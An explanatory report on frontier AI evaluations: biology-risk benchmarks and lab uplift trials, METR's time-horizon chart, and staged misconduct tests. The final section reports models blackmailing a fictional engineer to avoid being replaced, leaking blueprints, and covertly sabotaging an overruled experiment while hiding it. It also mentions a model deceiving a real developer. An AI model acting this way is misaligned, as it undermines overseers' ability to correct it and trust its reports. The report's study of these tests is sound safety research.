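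Specialists agree with the answer key only about a fifth of the time, so the key may partly reflect the habits of the laboratories that wrote it. The rise in model scores counts against this explanation, because a model could hardly reach 60% on a mostly arbitrary key unless it had seen the answers. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because SecureBio licenses its tests to developers, unlike WMDP, which is free to download. Restricting access keeps the questions out of training data and away from people who might misuse them, but few independent virologists can then check them.

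A human baseline is most useful while models score below it, because developers can then cite the gap as a reason to think the risk is low. A METR post (2026) by a co-author of a later laboratory trial notes that o3 beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, and that scores like this can no longer be used to rule out danger. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, has since found that many questions no longer separate newer models from older ones, and that recent gains are concentrated in the hard tasks thought to matter most for real risks.

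Newer tests measure how well a model can do a job on a computer. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives models software tools to design DNA sequences or write instructions for a laboratory robot. The eight models it covers matched or exceeded a human expert baseline that took 175 hours of work to collect. Anthropic and OpenAI cite its tasks in their system cards.

### What the companies did with the virology results

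The VCT team sent its results to the main developers months before publication, then gave *TIME* the story exclusively. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told the magazine that it would be reckless for companies not to have good safeguards within six months. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted lawmakers to require testing before release, because under a voluntary system the most careful companies take on the burden of testing while others can skip it.

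Anthropic reported its VCT scores in system cards but proposed no specific measures in response, and Google declined to comment. OpenAI told *TIME* that it had released o3 and the smaller o4-mini with new protections against biological misuse. It said these had caught 98.7% of unsafe conversations about biology in a thousand hours of adversarial testing.

xAI left the clearest paper trail. In February 2025 it published a draft risk framework that acknowledged the VCT study and said the company would "potentially utilize" safeguards on virology questions. A company that names a study in its own policy has at least read it. But xAI's Seoul promise fell due that month anyway, and "potentially" commits it to very little. There was also a personal connection: one of WMDP's authors, Jimmy Ba, worked at xAI. Ideas may have reached the company that way without any help from a benchmark score.

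### Why Anthropic turned on its third safety level

Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 protections for a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not find that Opus 4 could do this. However, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on key tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic therefore could not rule out that Opus 4 needed the stronger protections. It also wanted practice in running them before they became essential.

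The best evidence that the tests mattered is that Anthropic treated two models differently. It launched Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 but kept Sonnet 4 under the older ASL-2 protections because its results had not come close to the threshold. Anthropic would have had little reason to leave Sonnet 4 out if it had wanted the new safeguards only for publicity. The models also differed in a controlled trial of weapons planning. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies, reports that people using Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, and people using Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high.

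The results for Opus 4 supported a decision that Anthropic had largely made already. Soon after launching Sonnet 3.7, it decided that its next most advanced model would get stronger protections, whether or not tests showed a need for them. Earlier tests contributed to that decision, since Sonnet 3.7 had shown some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons and Anthropic expected the trend to continue. The evidence that testing influenced the decision is therefore Anthropic's own stated reason, which fits the dates but has the usual weakness that Anthropic chose the tests and wrote the explanation. This evidence supports a claim about biology testing as a whole rather than about VCT, which Anthropic did not single out in giving its reasons, though it had consulted SecureBio about how an attack might happen.

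Anthropic added classifiers, which are AI models that read what users ask and what Claude writes, and block a narrow range of harmful material as it appears. At first they covered only biological weapons. They were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably defeat a model's defences, rather than to block single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic chose this target because its advisers thought an attacker would need help over many conversations. Vetted scientific users could apply for exemptions. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to make theft harder, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which slow the copying of a model's very large files. The safeguards used extra computing power and wrongly blocked some legitimate questions. Anthropic reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that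 Opus 4 didn't need them.

### OpenAI's "High" rating

OpenAI followed in July 2025 by treating ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. That rating requires safeguards before release. OpenAI also called the step precautionary, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model met its threshold of being able to help a novice cause severe biological harm.

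Both companies thus acted because they could not rule out a risk. Hindustan Times gives the same reason for the measures that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took that year. It adds that results like those from VCT influenced such decisions, but quotes no one at a company saying so. OpenAI had already strengthened its biological safeguards in April, before any of its models had the High rating, so the rating formalised a change that was under way. OpenAI's system cards show that it uses biology tests, but they don't reveal whether a lower score would have led to a different rating.

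### Biosecurity in the AI Action Plan

In July 2025, the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*. It puts CAISI in charge of evaluating the most capable models for national security risks, working with developers and agencies that have relevant expertise. The law firm Steptoe lists biosecurity among the subjects the plan proposes for this work. Another passage, "Invest in Biosecurity", is mostly about stopping malicious customers from buying from companies that make DNA to order, because the administration says AI could open new ways for malicious people to make harmful pathogens. The plan names neither WMDP nor VCT.

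Biosecurity groups had asked for much of this. In a submission that spring, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) recommended that the government develop ways to test models for biosecurity risks and keep its existing framework for screening DNA orders. The plan matches the submission in content and timing, but that is weak evidence that the submission, or any benchmark, changed the plan. According to the center's guide to the plan, the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum on AI had contained a similar provision on testing. That memorandum dates from October 2024, six months before the VCT results appeared, so the results cannot have produced the idea. They may have helped it survive the change of president, since SecureBio was briefing officials at the time, but no public document shows this.

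Britain committed more money in autumn 2026, when it set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up medical research and ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, so up to two-thirds of the money could come from companies whose models raise much of the concern.

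### From the screen to the laboratory bench

The main objection to all these tests is that answering questions about experiments is not the same as making a weapon. Sceptics first argued that a chatbot only repeats what a search engine would find. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer, for *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), that getting an assembled answer is starkly different from hunting, probably in vain, for the pieces. The newer argument is that experiments take practical skill and judgement, and fail for reasons that no textbook covers. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has collected oral histories of cold war weapons programmes, points out that a person who needs a model's help is badly placed to notice when it is wrong.

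Finding out whether AI helps people do biology work requires testing them in a laboratory, and the trials published before 2026 were tiny. Anthropic ran one with eight people and found no evidence of uplift. In a pilot with ten people, the group with AI did somewhat better, but the trial was far too small to be conclusive.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block help with dangerous biology. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone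 with a harmless virus on tasks that resemble the steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in methods, and the staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

Before the trial began, the researchers chose as their main measure whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio between the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

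So few people finished that the trial provided little evidence on its main question. The researchers had designed it expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled results from all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate, the most informative in the study, makes a large effect unlikely for those models and users but leaves a modest one quite plausible.

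In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But heavier users of the models did no better than light users, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

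Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the trial's AI group would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of the internet group. METR's post reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk after seeing the results. This is unusually direct evidence of a study affecting opinion, although it comes from one of the study's authors and concerns estimates, not decisions. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

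Tests done on a computer gave very different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices sets of biology questions and computing tasks, including VCT, and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that this was a rise from about 5% to 17%, so most answers were still wrong. Only ten people, none with a scientific background, took the multiple-choice and written tests, so the 28% that novices with AI scored on VCT depends on a handful of participants. The models scored far higher on their own. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that AI may help much more with digital work than in the lab, and suggests that people with some university biology could gain more than novices because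 they ask better questions.

### What defenders of the tests reply

SecureBio disputes that poor manual skill explains the laboratory result. With RAND, it reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks, focusing on the DNA assembly task. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, when many had asked for several sets that happened to include the right ones. Only 29 then used a combination and a method that could have worked. Of those, 12 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% of the original 56. The models had often given wrong advice on a step done entirely on a computer, and the 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

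This is a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but a weaker defence of benchmarks. The models participants used had beaten virologists on VCT, yet they often failed to help a novice choose the right items from a list, so their scores overstated their usefulness even for a task done on screen. The 41% is also an upper estimate, since the people who chose correctly may have been more able in the laboratory too, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the others might have failed anyway.

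A second SecureBio article, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that inexperience is a weak defence against misuse, because the simplest routes need only basic skills. Active Site's results partly support this: more than half of the novices without AI learned to keep cells alive, which specialists had expected to be hard. But if novices can learn a skill from YouTube, a model gives them little extra help. The argument is therefore a stronger case for controlling who can buy DNA than for restricting chatbots.

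The laboratory results do not show that Anthropic and OpenAI were wrong to act. Both had said only that they could not rule out a serious increase in risk, and a trial whose range runs up to 2.62 does not rule one out either, especially for models released after it ended. METR's post defends acting early because classifiers probably take months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to prove the danger will not have them ready. The post proposes large trials about twice a year to check whether benchmark scores are still meaningful. It puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT. Active Site planned a second trial for later in 2026.

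## METR's time-horizon chart

METR's best-known work is a chart that tracks AI progress broadly. It plots each model's time horizon against its release date. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to early 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, and growth has since sped up. The chart does not define capability thresholds or specify safeguards, and most of its visible influence has been on forecasts, news coverage and investors' arguments.

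### From tasks to a time horizon

A score of 62% on a programming benchmark is a poor guide to what a model could do at work, and most benchmarks saturate too quickly to be used to compare models released several years apart. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed using the time a task takes humans as a common unit.

METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. It takes 56 minutes to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and then convert it. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster. A program can score every task without human judgement.

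Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, made timed attempts at most of the tasks. Their more than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. METR sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. If one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long (√(1 × 4)), whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the time themselves.

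AI models attempt the same tasks as agents, with tools that let them run commands and respond to the results. In the original study, each model tried each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length:

p = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p = σ(0) = 0.5, so h is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time.

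Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the predicted chance of success is σ(0.6 × 2) = σ(1.2), or about 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, and the chance falls to 23%. For an 80% chance, the input to σ has to be about 1.39, so the task must be 1.39 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings shorter than four hours. The model's 80% horizon is therefore about 48 minutes.

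Real models show a similar gap. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), a reanalysis of their data, puts the ratio at about a quarter. On the invented model's curve, the 99% horizon would be little more than a minute, but nobody could confirm such a figure with METR's tasks. One of the original paper's main authors, in a later note for METR on its limitations, estimates that confirming one would take about 300 highly varied, almost error-free tasks at each length.

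The time horizon is a simple idea that is easy to misread, and METR has published lists of the misreadings. Horizons are measured by how long tasks take people, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for four hours. Agents usually finish much faster than people do. Nor does a model have a 50% chance of success on every task at its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had an estimated horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a new hire or a freelancer, and an experienced employee would often be much faster.

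According to the note on limitations, a company cannot hand over every task shorter than the horizon to an AI, because some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of automation. The model may need help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

### Faster growth and wider error bars

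In the March 2025 paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, about 50 minutes. A revised version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), added OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. The revised estimate of the horizon's doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240. If the trend held, models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. But o3 was above the trend line, which suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024.

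Kwa and colleagues also read transcripts of failed attempts to see what had improved. In 12 of 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had not worked. OpenAI's later o1 did this in only 2 of 32. It gave up too early more often than GPT-4 did, although its failures came on harder tasks.

METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the measurements in January, with 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The doubling time of the time horizon since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, using the old estimates for the oldest models. For models released since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131, and for those released since 2024, from 109 to 89. Much of this apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks. With the new set, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 dropped by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them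 steeper.

In mid-January, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. In February, METR estimated that Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate was more than double that for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her software forecasts had been much too cautious, but warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally.

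The table compares this estimate, as Cotra gives it, with five from version 1.1.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Upper limit divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | 2.2 |
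| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

The last interval is so wide because of saturation. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few left with which to find the limit of its ability. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

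METR responded with a new set of tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues introduced on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

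The models did worse on open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason may be that developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and receives a reward for success. This method works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can in much of coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply to a question like which research direction to pursue.

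### Why the slope is sturdier than the points

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published by a LessWrong user on 29 November, tested how much the chart depends on its figures for how long people take to do each task. METR treats these times as exactly known, though some come from one or two attempts and others are estimates. The reanalysis carried this uncertainty through to the final results. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

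If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, then every model's true horizon is twice the published one. On a logarithmic scale, doubling every horizon moves the whole line up by the same distance and doesn't change its slope.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and there is much less evidence about errors of this kind. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1, and estimated the rest. On the published figures, the longest horizon grew from about one hour to about 12 between February 2025 and February 2026, doubling every 3.3 months. If METR had overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of two, the true horizon for Opus 4.6 might be six hours, and the doubling time would be 4.6 months. According to the note on limitations, such an error could distort the acceleration seen in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger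 professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are, but only METR has the data to test this.

The 80% horizons are less reliable than the 50% ones. METR's first measurement of Opus 4.5 gave a record 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. Part of the gap may come from the formula. It has only two adjustable numbers, h and β, so when a model does unexpectedly well on very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens, which can lower the 80% horizon even if the model is no worse at short tasks.

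Doublings may not all be equally hard either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI models, difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30, and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed the range where difficulty hardly rises between GPT-4 in early 2023 and o1 in late 2024, so some of the rapid growth in horizons in those years may be due more to the tasks than to better models. That cannot explain the growth since then, which has been in the range where difficulty rises more steeply.

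### Forecasts and headlines

Forecasters quickly took up the chart because they could extend its straight line into the future. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over the work of improving AI and progress accelerates sharply. The group has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". But the forecast depends heavily on an assumption about how much easier or harder each doubling will be than the last, and METR's data can barely test it. According to the note on limitations, changing that one number in the group's model can move the arrival of an AI that fully automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

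Journalists brought the chart to a much larger audience. Kevin Roose wrote in *The New York Times* that optimists were using it to argue that human-level AI was close, while people worried about safety were using it to argue that disaster was close. In *The Atlantic*, Rogé Karma treated it as evidence that the boom in AI investment was not simply a bubble. Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said the benchmark was how many people first encountered the case that AI will matter a great deal.

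By early 2026, the chart had reached local radio. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), published in Britain on 25 February, described a tech world that sometimes seemed to hang on the latest update to one graph, and said the newest results had turned the mood from feverish to panicked. Lee thinks the chart, and the figure for Opus 4.6 in particular, did a lot to create an impression of accelerating progress. That estimate had an upper limit of 66 hours, so the chart was getting some of its most prominent coverage when its newest point was at its least precise. Newsroom America gave the original chart's doubling time as four months, which is close to the later figure for models since 2023 but well short of the seven months that Kwa and colleagues reported.

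### Benchmark tasks and real work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart gets undue attention because it reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He relies partly on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and ordinary work. A computer has to be able to score each task, which leaves little room for judgement. The agent does not have to cooperate or compete with anyone, it rarely has to use a limited resource sparingly, and few of the tasks penalise mistakes. Witkin also objects that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

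The reanalysis largely answers the second objection, at least for the trend, because unusually fast or slow testers shift all the horizons together. The first is harder to answer. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. They found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but were improving at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the set. However, METR scored even the messier tasks automatically, so this comparison cannot show how models perform in an office.

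METR's follow-up work found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when a model had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. The note on limitations puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The time a task takes people is also sometimes a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* points out that models fail at some spatial puzzles that people solve almost instantly, and quickly finish other tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

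The most specific criticism came from the writer Ramez Naam on the day of METR's November update. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he compared the chart with figures that Google and OpenAI had released on their own researchers' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, agents could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. He calculated that estimates based on METR's trend were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's, and that the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

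Naam compared these figures with estimates for the newest models, not with METR's own measurements of them. He converted the models' scores on a general index of AI ability into horizons, using the relationship between the two among models METR had already tested. The two sets of figures are also based on different people's working times. When METR tried its method on a few repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At that ratio, a task that an OpenAI researcher could finish in 16 minutes might take one of METR's testers between 80 minutes and nearly five hours. Dividing Naam's gaps by 5 to 18 leaves a difference of about two to eight times. He accepts that experts' familiarity with their own work could account for a factor of up to ten. The rest of the gap is probably real, and it matters for anyone who uses the chart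 to forecast what companies can automate.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. In OpenAI's data, however, the length of task agents can complete grew faster at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026 and 46% in October, while their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March. At that level of success, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months, which at least keeps pace with METR's original trend.

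Averages like these also combine very different kinds of work, so a single horizon for "research" would hide most of the variation between tasks. OpenAI's agents, for example, succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

### Investors, officials and the public

In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of agents on long tasks. Extending METR's seven-month doubling, they expected agents to work reliably on tasks that take an expert a full day by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037. A century of full-time work is about 200,000 hours, while the longest task in METR's original set takes about 30 hours. Most work that lasts months also involves other people, whereas none of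 METR's original tasks required an agent to interact with a human. The note on limitations therefore warns against speculating about what horizons of months or years would mean.

Some people in AI safety think the chart has helped investors more than the public. One of them, who contributed a task to METR's own set, now regrets that kind of work. These critics argue that AI companies and their backers profit from automation, while everyone else bears much of the risk. A good forecast of progress is most useful to people who can invest in it, and anyone who uses AI every day already has a fair idea of what it can do. The chart might even help cause the growth it measures. Moore's law is the observation that computer chips improve at a steady exponential rate, and chip companies came to treat it as a schedule they had to keep. AI companies could do the same with METR's line.

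The chart cannot have caused the original trend, because METR published it after developers had released the models on it. It is harder to say whether the chart has sped up progress since then. The Sequoia essay shows that prominent investors found it useful in making their case, but not that they would have invested less without it. The charge is more convincing as a criticism of how METR presents the result. Unlike RAND's evaluators, METR doesn't attach a risk threshold or a suggested action to its result, so readers can use it to argue for regulation as easily as for investment.

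Supporters reply that governments also need to know how fast AI is improving. The chart is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a major review of the science of AI capabilities and risks, according to the explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, used it to argue for early regulation and strong safeguards against misuse. METR also has direct contact with officials. Besides its work for the European AI Office, it lists on its website a partnership with UK AISI and membership of a NIST consortium and a California task force on cybersecurity. These citations and working relationships help the chart reach policymakers, but they are weak evidence that it has changed any decision. The relationships also cover much more than the chart, since METR reviews companies' risk reports and investigates incidents.

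There is somewhat better evidence that the method has influenced how companies report on themselves. OpenAI now groups the results of its internal research tasks by how many hours of human work each would take, much as METR does, and Google has published a similar chart. OpenAI also wants the law to require AI developers to publish signs that AI is speeding up their research. Such a law could bring METR's unit into regulation. METR was not the first to propose the unit. Kwa and colleagues credit Richard Ngo, who suggested in 2023 that AI could be compared with experts given a set amount of time for a task.

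## Staged tests in which models resorted to blackmail

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported a test in which the model tried to blackmail a fictional engineer. Unlike the biology tests and METR's chart, which measure what a model can do, this test examined what a model will do when misconduct would serve its goals. UK AISI calls that a significantly harder scientific problem. Fourteen months later, another Claude model tried to deceive a real software developer during a UK AISI test, so researchers could compare staged misconduct with real misconduct.

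### The scene and the choice it left

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes a test in which the model worked as an assistant at an invented company. Company emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. According to the result quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the replacement was more capable and shared the model's values, and did so more often when they implied that the replacement had different values.

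Anthropic designed the test so that the model could either threaten the engineer or accept being replaced. When the model had other options, it usually chose milder ones, such as pleading with the people in charge.

In June 2025, Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment* extended the test to 16 models from several companies. According to The Decoder, each model handled email for an invented company, with access to sensitive data and no human checking its messages. The model then received information that a manager who was having an affair planned to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. VentureBeat reports blackmail rates of 65% to 96% for leading models that faced both a threat of replacement and a conflict between their goals and the company's. In other scenarios,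 models leaked defence blueprints or took actions that could have led to a person's death.

Anthropic also varied the pressure on the models. Either a threat of replacement or a conflict of goals could be enough to lead to blackmail. When neither was present, the models did not resort to it. Explicit instructions against such conduct reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it.

A rate of 96% describes one scene, run many times. The risk in ordinary use also depends on how often such a scene comes up:

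P(blackmail) = P(scene arises) × P(blackmail, given the scene)

The study measured only how often models attempt blackmail once they are in a situation like this. If such a situation arose once in ten million working sessions, a 96% blackmail rate would mean about one attempt in ten million sessions. Nobody has a good estimate of how often these situations arise, and that frequency will change as companies give AI agents more access and less supervision.

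### From the system card to the headlines

Early coverage mentioned that the scene was staged, but usually not in the headline. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), published on 23 May, explained in the article that the emails were fictional. Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived" the same day. The Decoder reported in its headline that Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed an engineer, and in the article described a simulation in which the model "sometimes started showing a mind of its own".

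The Decoder also opened by saying that Anthropic was treating the model as safety-critical after tests revealed blackmail and other troubling behaviour, so a reader could easily conclude that the blackmail result had triggered the new safeguards. In the next paragraph, The Decoder gave Anthropic's stated reason, which was concern about biological and other weapons.

Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, called the blackmail one of the system card's most entertaining details and noted that it had attracted a lot of media attention before Anthropic published the larger study. That study led to more news coverage. VentureBeat wrote that the systems "deliberately chose harmful actions", while Fortune (2025) reported Anthropic's warning that the tests limited the models' choices.

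*Agentic Misalignment* itself contains dramatic language that reporters could quote. In passages reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), it attributes the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" and not to confusion or error. The same passages state that Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. Reporters could quote this too, but it makes a less compelling story.

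None of this coverage is evidence that anyone in government acted on the result.

### Contrived scenes, suspicious models and human motives

Critics object that Anthropic built a scenario that left models almost no option but blackmail, then reported that they chose it. Anthropic replies that these are stress tests, meant to find failures before agents have enough authority to do damage. In a follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) warn against using the misconduct rates to rank models, because they deliberately searched for scenarios that would produce misconduct and often tailored the details to particular models.

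In one of Lynch and colleagues' scenes, an AI agent on an invented research project has objected to an experiment, and its managers have overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one of its 20 runs, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs combined. But Lynch and colleagues had refined the scene mainly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and a different version might have led another model to act covertly. The sample is also small, so Gemini's 11 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 74%.

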